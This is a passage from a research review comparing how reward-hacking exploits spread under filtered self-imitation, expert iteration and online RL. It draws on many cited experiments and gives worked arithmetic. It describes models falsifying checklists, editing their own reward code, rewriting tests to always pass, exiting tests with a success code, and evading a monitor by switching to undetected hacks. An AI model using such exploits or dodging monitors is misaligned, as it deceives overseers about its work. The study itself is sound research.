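Lai and colleagues did not test filtered self-imitation, but an ideal filter can multiply a behavior's rate by at most 1/p per round, where p is the fraction of samples it accepts. In a related Qwen run, the model began with 44% accuracy. If the filter accepted 44% of samples, one round would raise a behavior's rate from 0.2% to at most about 0.45%. This is far below the 40–98% reached with online reinforcement learning, but those rates came after hundreds of updates rather than one round.

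### Temperature, samples per task and difficulty

Sampling temperature can change the chance of discovery more than the number of samples does. The model divides its logits by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities, which raises the odds of one option against another to the power 1/T. Suppose an exploit depends on a single unlikely choice with odds of about 1 in 10,000 at T = 1. At T = 0.8, the setting in the Qwen runs of Lai and colleagues, the odds fall to 1 in 100,000. At T = 1.2, they rise to about 1 in 2,200. A 95% chance of discovery then takes about 300,000 samples at T = 0.8 and 6,500 at T = 1.2.

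Real exploits usually take many tokens, and a high temperature also adds errors, so an exploit that needs a long stretch of exact code may become less likely to work. Developers still have good reasons to raise the temperature. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that high-temperature sampling helped a model keep improving late in training, when its answers might otherwise have become too uniform. A comparison of training methods should use the same temperature for both, or one will have an advantage in finding exploits.

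Once an exploit has become the model's most likely answer, sampling at a higher temperature makes it less common. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to tamper with the test did so in 96.3% of answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and in 85.0% at temperature 1.

Drawing more samples per task can make hacking start at an earlier training step, but not necessarily after fewer samples in total. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with a planted loophole. In most runs, the model could define its own test function, which the checker would then run. In the rest, it could special-case the examples in the prompt. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers were exploits. Raising the number of samples per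 task from 16 to 32 or 64 could bring the onset forward. But those runs kept 16 tasks in each batch, so a run with 64 samples per task drew four times as many answers per step as one with 16.

A model's exploit rate before training did not determine when hacking took over. Some models with a higher initial rate reached this onset later than models with a lower one. The onset also varied by chance, and the medians of two sets of five runs that differed only in random seed were 24% apart on average.

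Hacking also took over earlier when training began with the easy problems than under many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with easy problems leaves the hard ones for the end, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already found. Orderings they chose with a simulation of the training process delayed the onset of hacking by 97% on average in real runs. In a single round of filtered self-imitation, task order can't affect which exploits enter the dataset, because every sample comes from the same model.

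Difficulty affects both methods, however. Extra sampling on hard tasks is a natural way to balance a dataset, but if the model can't solve a task honestly, any accepted answer must be an exploit, and a developer who keeps sampling until something passes will eventually find one. Suppose the model can readily solve 900 of 1,000 tasks and can't solve the other 100, and each sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit. With four samples per task, the 100 unsolvable tasks will most likely add nothing to the dataset. With 1,000 samples on each of them, about ten will add an exploit. If the developer keeps one accepted answer per task, exploits then make up about 1% of the dataset.

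Tasks that are too easy can also help an exploit spread if it earns a separate bonus. In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" while asking the model to follow explicit writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule, which it almost never did, half of its answers contained the word after 38 steps. When it had only one rule, which it already followed, this took 47 steps. It took 77 steps with seven rules and partial credit, which let the model steadily improve at the actual task. A pass-or-fail checker would not reproduce the result for easy tasks, because GRPO makes no update when every answer passes.

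### Letting the model reflect before filtering

So far, each sample has been an independent attempt, but a model that can see its earlier failures may find an exploit it would almost never produce on a first try. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested this with OpenAI models in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. In one task, the model had to report whether someone had completed a checklist before an expensive training run. Some items were unfinished, but only a false report that everything was done earned a high reward. After each low-scoring attempt, the model saw its reward, reflected on how to improve, and tried again in the same conversation, without any updates to its weights.

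With reflection, gpt-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2% of these conversations, compared with none of 10,240 single attempts. A conversation contains several attempts, but even with ten per conversation, 2% is about 0.2% per attempt, while zero in 10,240 implies a rate below about 0.03%. More capable models found the strategy more often and after fewer reflections.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar pattern when models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and the solution hidden somewhere they could find it. Models often played several games before finding the solution, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Memory alone can therefore produce the same discovery and repetition that online RL produces through weight updates.

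McKee-Reid and colleagues then used both ways of sampling for expert iteration. They trained gpt-4o-mini on up to four exploitable tasks in turn, from flattering a user to falsifying the checklist. For each task, they sampled attempts from the latest model and fine-tuned it on those that scored above a threshold. Every sample was a single attempt in one version, while the other allowed the model up to five attempts with reflection and added only the successful attempt to the dataset. Both versions had the same budget of 2.2 million output tokens over the four tasks.

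A fifth task, run without reflection, let the models edit the code that calculated their own reward. The models tampered with their reward in two of the three training runs that used reflection and in none of the three that didn't, though tampering was very rare even where it occurred.

Dataset sizes help explain the difference. On the first task, where the exploit was easy to find, single attempts yielded 282 to 336 training examples per run, compared with 71 to 91 with reflection, which spent much of the budget on retries. On the third task, two of the single-attempt runs collected fewer than the required ten examples, so their training stopped. Two of the runs with reflection collected 12 and 45 examples and went on to the fourth task. Reflection therefore reduced the supply of common exploits but gave the filter more chances to select a rare one. Fine-tuning then taught the model to use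 a strategy on its first attempt that it had previously found only after failing.

Three runs per version are too few to be confident about the final result. If reflection made no difference and two of the six runs showed tampering, there would be a one in five chance that both used reflection. The tasks also gave a high reward only for exploits, so every example in the dataset was an exploit. The experiment tests how exploits are found, not whether they can compete with honest answers, and it includes no online RL. Still, both versions used the same update rule and differed only in how they generated samples. If a comparison let only one training method retry, readers could easily mistake the effect of retrying for an effect of the method.

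### Models that can exploit but usually don't

An exploit can also be rare because a model seldom looks for one, even if it could find one. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit and tried to teach the exploits to Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters through RL. The researchers varied the settings and gave some models feedback and a second attempt, but the models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the measured hacking rate rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and some of that rise came from honest programs with bugs that passed weak tests.

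The researchers then fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B (an open model from OpenAI) both found about 35% of them, but without that instruction, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

EleutherAI suspects that this reluctance explains the slow learning under RL. This is plausible because RL can only reinforce what the model does unprompted, but the post doesn't report a matching RL run with GPT-OSS. Experiments by Khalifa and colleagues show that Qwen models don't resist all exploits, although the loophole in those experiments was much easier to find because the prompt displayed the test file.

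EleutherAI's follow-up, *reward hacking indicators*, shows how hard it is to measure a rare exploit before it spreads. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploits and tracked how often it used others. At the first checkpoint, they found two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. With only two cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 1,400. Four kinds of exploit did not appear in the early checkpoints, yet the model was using them in 44% of attempts by the last checkpoint measured.

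To detect such exploits sooner, they started the model's reasoning with text that led toward an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, this method underestimated the exploit rate by a factor of several hundred to 100,000. It missed most early exploits because they did not begin with a plan to exploit. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits came from reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% of 192 at a later one. The first exploits were apparently accidental, and only later ones looked deliberate. A filter accepts both kinds, so screening the model's reasoning for suspicious words would miss many of the exploits that enter an early dataset. However, these results come from fine-tuning on supplied exploits, and the first exploits in an RL run may look different.

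### When fine-tuning data already contains exploits

Discovery matters less if the model has already learned the exploit in an earlier stage of training. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with o4-mini's answers to their number puzzles. About 1.2% of those answers were hacks. They first ran GRPO on eight models without fine-tuning. Only two learned to hack, although each run drew more than 100,000 samples. The other six got better at the puzzles.

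Of those six, only Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked heavily during RL after fine-tuning on the o4-mini answers, and both had hacking rates close to zero when RL began. The fine-tuning data may also have determined the type of exploit. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through RL alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. This evidence is weaker because the two models differ in size as well as training.

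Another experiment varied the share of exploits in fine-tuning datasets of 2,000 answers each. After RL, Llama-3.2-3B hacked about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it reached that rate sooner when the share was higher. Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 19% of the time when the share was 5%, and 45–52% of the time at the higher shares.

The share of exploits seems to matter more than their number. The much larger original dataset contained about 187 exploits, and Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on it. The smaller dataset with a 5% share had only 100 exploits but led to a hacking rate of about 80%. The hacked share q of the fine-tuning set influenced how far later online RL spread the exploit, even when the model's exploit rate between the two stages was too low to notice.

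Khalifa and colleagues also removed every hack from the o4-mini dataset before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, then ran the same RL. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried. They had to check the answers for correctness only once, because the dataset was fixed before training. Online RL keeps producing new answers, so a developer would have to check for exploits at every step. Khalifa and colleagues also tried this on a model fine-tuned on the contaminated data. Reducing the reward for detected hacks kept the hacking rate below 20% and let honest performance recover.

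## Reusing samples and repeating rounds

Developers usually train on a filtered dataset more than once. In the earlier example, 25,600 samples yielded about 5,600 accepted answers, including two or three exploits. Over five passes, the model trains on about 28,000 examples, counting repeats, and 10 to 15 of them are exploits. The hacked share q of the training data stays the same, and extra passes can't add an exploit that the model didn't produce during sampling.

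Repetition does change how firmly the model learns each answer. Suppose q is 9.1% on each of 1,000 tasks and the developer keeps one accepted answer per task. About 91 of the kept answers will be exploits. One light training pass may barely shift the model toward the kept answers. If the model trains on the set enough times to memorize it, it will exploit the checker on almost every attempt at those 91 tasks and solve the other 909 correctly. The average exploit rate is still 9.1%, but sampling a second round will yield almost only exploits on the 91 tasks, so the effect of which answer happened to be kept becomes permanent. Keeping several different answers per task makes this less likely.

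GRPO in its original form uses each batch once and discards it. An exploit gets another update only if the updated model produces it again, so it can become common or disappear within a few dozen steps. PPO makes several passes over each batch, but at the usual setting its clipping rule stops an accepted answer from pushing up a token's probability once that probability is 20% higher than when the batch was sampled. If an exploit depends on one unlikely token, its probability can therefore double in about four batches, however many passes the developer makes over each. Ordinary fine-tuning has no clipping rule, so repeated passes over the same accepted answer can keep raising its probability.

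Xiong and colleagues measured how clipping affects accuracy. Plain filtered self-imitation averaged 52.3% on their mathematics benchmarks with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Correcting for the age of the samples and adding clipping raised this to 56.1%, while the correction without clipping did worse than the plain version. They did not count exploits, so any effect of clipping on their spread is an inference from the formula.

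### Schedules between one round and continual sampling

Xiong and colleagues compared filtered self-imitation with GRPO, drawing new answers at every iteration for both methods. Early in training, filtered self-imitation moved away from the starting model faster, as measured by KL divergence. Its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's next-token choices are, also fell faster, and its progress slowed after about 100 iterations. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept entropy steadier in a Llama model and improved its later results.

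Low entropy could make a model less likely to find a new exploit, because its answers vary less. But if the model already produces an exploit often, the loss of variety can remove the legitimate alternatives. A developer can't determine from entropy alone which has happened.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the model that generated the answers. They also ran GRPO with fresh samples at every step. The chat results are win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, with GPT-4 as the judge.

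| Training | Generating model refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | Not reported |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

Performance was much worse without refreshing, but on mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step. At 64 problems per step, 100 steps cover 6,400 problems, so expert iteration that samples 6,400 problems per round and trains on them once would follow much the same schedule as a run that almost matched online training. For chat, the 100-step interval was too unstable to use. That run had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 steps went through all of them about three times.

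Lanchantin and colleagues did not measure an exploit rate either, but they noticed one exploit in the chat runs. The reward model favored long answers, and the trained models' answers grew longer under both online and periodic sampling. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints using a score adjusted for length. They give no figures showing whether answers grew faster with more frequent refreshes. If refreshing affects exploits as it affects accuracy, a few dozen rounds of expert iteration could spread them about as far as online RL does, while a single round would not.

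### Does cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Many developers train on a fixed dataset first and run online RL afterwards. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that keeping the model close to its starting point in the first stage makes reward hacking worse in the second. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on a public set of preference pairs, using three strengths of the constraint that keeps it close to the reference model. They then trained each version online on grade-school math problems, using three small reward models to score its answers, and measured true accuracy against the exact answers.

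Their measure of damage adds up how much more the reward models' score grew than true accuracy over the online run. The total was 31.1 under the loosest constraint, 43.0 under the middle one and 145.8 under the tightest. They attribute the increase to entropy, arguing that a tightly constrained model gives less varied answers and so encounters the reward models' blind spots sooner.

The measurements don't support that explanation. Entropy after the offline stage was between 0.81 and 0.82 in all three versions, and the most constrained model's entropy rose slightly during online training. The theory is also inconsistent. The paper states that entropy cannot rise as the constraint tightens, but the proof in its appendix ends with the result that entropy cannot fall.

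The damage figures are hard to interpret. The strength of the KL penalty in the online stage was proportional to the strength of the offline constraint, so the three runs differed in both stages. The measure also divides each score by its starting value and ignores periods when accuracy outgrew the reward. In the loosest run, the gap between reward and accuracy on this measure fell as low as minus three million. A starting accuracy of zero would produce numbers of that size, because the formula would then divide by about one ten-millionth. If that happened, the loosest run would register almost no damage whenever it solved any problems, whatever the reward scores were. The paper gives no error bars, and three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The claim may still be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The experiment also doesn't involve filtered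 self-imitation, since the offline data came from other models.

### Two tasks over several rounds

The pooling effect described earlier can raise the hacked share of a dataset from one round to the next, even under an ideal filter that leaves q unchanged on every task. For example, a model might answer correctly 50% of the time and use an exploit 1% of the time on an easy task, but answer correctly 0.5% of the time and use an exploit 2% of the time on a hard one. If the developer draws 100 samples from each task and pools the accepted answers, the expected counts are as follows.

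| | Easy: correct | Easy: exploits | Hard: correct | Hard: exploits | Pooled q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 50 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.6% |
| Round two | 98 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 41% |
| Round three | 98 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 41% |

Throughout, q is 2% on the easy task and 80% on the hard task. Pooled q rises because the hard task's share of the accepted answers grows from under 5% in round one to half in round two. A developer who audited the first dataset would find exploits in 5.6% of its answers, but the model trained on it would exploit the checker in 41% of its own.

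Some developers limit each task to the same number of accepted answers so that easy tasks don't dominate. With enough samples, the 41% is then reached in round one, because both tasks have equal weight from the start. If there are many tasks of each kind and at most one accepted answer is kept per task, drawing four samples per task gets accepted answers from only about 10% of the hard tasks, and q in the first dataset is 9%. With 100 samples per task, 92% of the hard tasks contribute and q is 39%.

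Adding old samples to new ones slows the rise. If the second dataset also includes everything accepted in round one, its q is 34%. Reusing samples would also slow a fall, because exploits from the first round remain in the data after the model has stopped producing them.

Online RL gradually reaches the same result if it behaves like the replicator dynamics described earlier, which also preserve q on each task. Under plain gradient ascent with a separate logit for each answer, the most common accepted answer to each task displaces all the others, so exploits disappear from the easy task and make up all the answers to the hard one. Pooled q then ends at 50%.

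All of these figures assume that a model trained on correct answers can reproduce them reliably. If it learns only to attempt the tasks honestly, with no higher success rate than before, pooled q in round two is 62% instead of 41%. Further rounds then raise q even on a single task. When honest attempts pass with probability u and the exploit always passes, each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct answers by 1/u. In the one-task example, which starts with 20% correct answers and 2% exploits, q is 9%, 33%, 71% and 92% in the first four datasets. This effect weakens as the model's honest success rate improves, so repeated filtering is most dangerous on tasks where learning has stalled.

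### Expert iteration on flawed rewards

In an actual network, the two tasks would share parameters, so an exploit learned on one could appear on the other. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, tested this with 15 rounds of expert iteration on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They built eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which the highest-scoring answer was not the one a helpful and honest assistant would give. In one set, a person asked about an event they hadn't seen, and the highest-scoring answer confirmed what the person believed. In another, the model chose between a good program and a list of if-else statements written to pass three test cases. One test case was wrong, so only the if-else statements passed all three.

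Four sets were for training and four for testing. In each round, the current model gave five answers to each of 400 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each. The model could reason in a hidden scratchpad that the scoring ignored. By the end, it chose the exploit 2.6 times as often, on average across the four test sets. The increase ranged from one percentage point, in a set about hiding complaints from an email user, to 19 points in the set about choosing programs.

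Selection this strong could saturate the training sets quickly. If a fifth of the answers to a prompt are exploits, the best of five is an exploit 67% of the time, and over 99% of the time after one round of perfect imitation. The transfer to questions that never passed through the filter is therefore the important result. A judging model that read the scratchpads found that the trained model reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer and, on the training sets, about what the other person believed. Such reasoning earns reward on all four training sets, so it may be what transferred.

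This experiment shows that exploits learned through filtered self-imitation can spread beyond the tasks in the training dataset. It provides little evidence about speed relative to online RL, which the researchers did not run. The conditions also favored exploitation, because every training prompt rewarded the exploit over the honest answer and the model could easily find the exploit among a few printed options. McKee-Reid and colleagues used expert iteration under similarly one-sided rewards and also found that exploits spread to a new task, though very rarely.

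### Ordinary test errors that did not spread

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the mistakes in a test suite that people already use. Problems in MBPP, a standard programming benchmark, come with about three tests each, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained three small models with GRPO on 250 of the problems. One set of runs rewarded answers that passed the original tests, and the other rewarded answers that passed the extra tests. Each model had five runs of 400 steps per condition, and Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

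Zhang calls an answer a false positive if it passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. In the runs rewarded by the original tests, false positives made up 14.5% of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no reliable trend. The share was also flat for Llama-3.2-1B and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with Llama and DeepSeek either, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a rise of about four percentage points.

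Not all false positives are exploits, because some of the extra tests reject good code. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives in the Qwen data using written rules and confirmed real bugs in 47.6% of them, which puts q at about 7%. The confirmed share was 45.4% and 62.8% for the other two models, though the review that produced the 62.8% figure was less thorough.

The bugs were already present before training. Zhang took 11 problems on which the same kind of wrong output kept earning reward, sampled the untrained models on them, and kept the answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these answers as after training. The models also didn't settle on one trick. On the problem with the most false positives, all 55 confirmed bugs came from different programs, and a search for signs of deliberate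 hacking found none.

Zhang did not run filtered self-imitation, but drew 16 samples per problem from each model before training, which shows roughly what the method's first dataset would have contained. Of the Qwen samples that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extra ones. The false-positive share after hundreds of online steps was therefore about the same as it would have been in the first filtered dataset.

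Fresh answers sampled during training exposed weak tests on 74 problems that had shown no false positives in the initial samples. Repeated passes over those initial samples could not have exposed them. But the 74 problems contributed so few false positives that the overall share hardly changed.

Training against the weaker tests did little measurable harm. In the Qwen runs, models trained against the stricter tests solved only 0.2 percentage points more of the problems outside the training set, and the analysis ruled out a difference above 0.75 points. Reward on the training problems was 8.4 points higher under the weaker tests, so training reward can be misleading even when exploits aren't growing.

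### Planted loopholes that took over

GRPO gives very different results when researchers build in a loophole that works on every task. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard competition problems for 500 steps. A model could pass any problem by ending the test program with a success code, returning an object that counts as equal to everything, or adding a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. The researchers described these exploits in the prompt or taught them through documents before RL began.

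For all four models, the pass rate under the exploitable checker rose well above the pass rate under a strict one, and in the prompted runs the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade hacking delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) describes a similar change in GPT-OSS-20B, which showed effectively no hacking before RL but hacked frequently after 360 steps, even though its instructions described the loopholes and told it not to use them.

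*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* used the number puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues with Qwen3-8B. After the model was fine-tuned on data containing hacks, 4.7% of its answers were hacks. GRPO then raised the share of answers using one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes, to more than half.

| Experiment | Parameters | What passes wrongly | Knowledge of exploits before RL | Result of GRPO or similar RL |
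|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1–1.5 billion | Different bugs on different tasks | No special preparation | Flat or falling over 400 steps |
| Hu and colleagues | 7–14 billion | The same three exploits on every task | From prompts or documents | Rose in all four models over 500 steps |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | 20 billion | The same few exploits on many tasks | From the prompt | From almost none to frequent over 360 steps |
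| *Gradient Routing* | 8 billion | The same test edits on every task | From fine-tuning; 4.7% hacks at the start | More than half of answers |

### Why some exploits grow and others stay flat

Training length can't explain the contrast, since the GPT-OSS run was shorter than Zhang's. Model size may contribute, but a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached a hacking rate of about 80% in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments.

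A better explanation is whether success with an exploit on one task makes the model more likely to use it on others. A command that ends the test program early works on every task, so every reward for it strengthens the same behavior. A program that mishandles negative numbers might pass one weak test suite and fail the next, so rewards for that mistake don't accumulate across tasks. Li and colleagues isolated this factor in their multiplication experiment, where q rose with the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer.

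A shortage of correct solutions also helps exploits spread, but Zhang's results suggest that it isn't enough on its own. On the problems with the weakest tests, wrong programs earned nearly 95% of the rewards in groups where some answers passed and others failed, and only 15% of those groups contained even one correct solution. Wrong programs could gain almost no further share of the rewards on these problems, and false positives didn't spread to other problems.

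Adding loopholes to tasks doesn't guarantee that hacking will grow. EleutherAI had more trouble than expected getting RL to produce hacking on its exploitable coding problems, and suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. In the cases where hacking did grow, the models all started with some knowledge of the loopholes or a habit of hacking.

No one planted a loophole in the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, yet the weak judge's errors made up a growing share of new credits. So whether a flaw is natural or planted doesn't fully explain the difference either. Touching on the right topic without making the required claim works on many questions, much like a test-ending command. Zhang's experiment and the ones with planted loopholes differ in several of these conditions at once, so comparing them can't show how much each condition matters.

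Hu and colleagues also ran a kind of repeated filtering without training. A model that had learned to hack wrote programs. A second model saw several that had passed the exploitable checker, then wrote its own. Its passing programs became the examples for the next model, and so on down a chain. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems that the models solved honestly no more than half the time, hacks persisted in several chains and multiplied in some.

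Their analysis of these chains leads to a rule much like the one for repeated rounds. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing programs are hacks, each model sees k examples, a single hacked example makes it hack with probability θ, and it succeeds honestly with probability u. About kx of the models see a hack, so the hacked fraction at the next step is roughly

kθx / u

With five examples and θ of 10%, hacks hold steady if u is 50% and grow fivefold per step if u is 10%. In a related test with ten examples from a different task or an earlier exchange, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85% of its programs and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

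### Removing exploits from the accepted set

A developer who could identify every exploit could delete them all before fine-tuning. Under an ideal filter, q would then be zero on every task that still had an accepted answer, but many hard tasks would have none. In the two-task example, honest answers to the hard task appear only 0.5% of the time, so with four samples per task, 98% of such tasks would drop out of the dataset. The model would get no direct training on them and might still produce four exploits for every correct answer. A later round of online RL could then reinforce those exploits.

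Such a relapse is not inevitable. Khalifa and colleagues avoided it with their cleaned dataset, but their model could already solve many of the puzzles without reward hacking.

Removing only some exploits can lead a model to switch to others. *Gradient Routing* penalized answers flagged by a monitor that recognized every test rewritten to always pass, but no other hack. The model stopped rewriting tests that way and instead deleted the part of the test that checks whether each number is used once. This second hack rose from 1.6% of answers to about 26%, while a developer relying on the monitor would have seen a hacking rate of zero. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

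The paper reports that discarding flagged answers also fails, because answers the monitor misses still earn full reward. After one round of ideal filtering, the undetected hacks would stay in the same ratio to correct answers. Over repeated rounds, they would become more common wherever they passed more reliably than honest attempts, and the same monitor would miss them each time.
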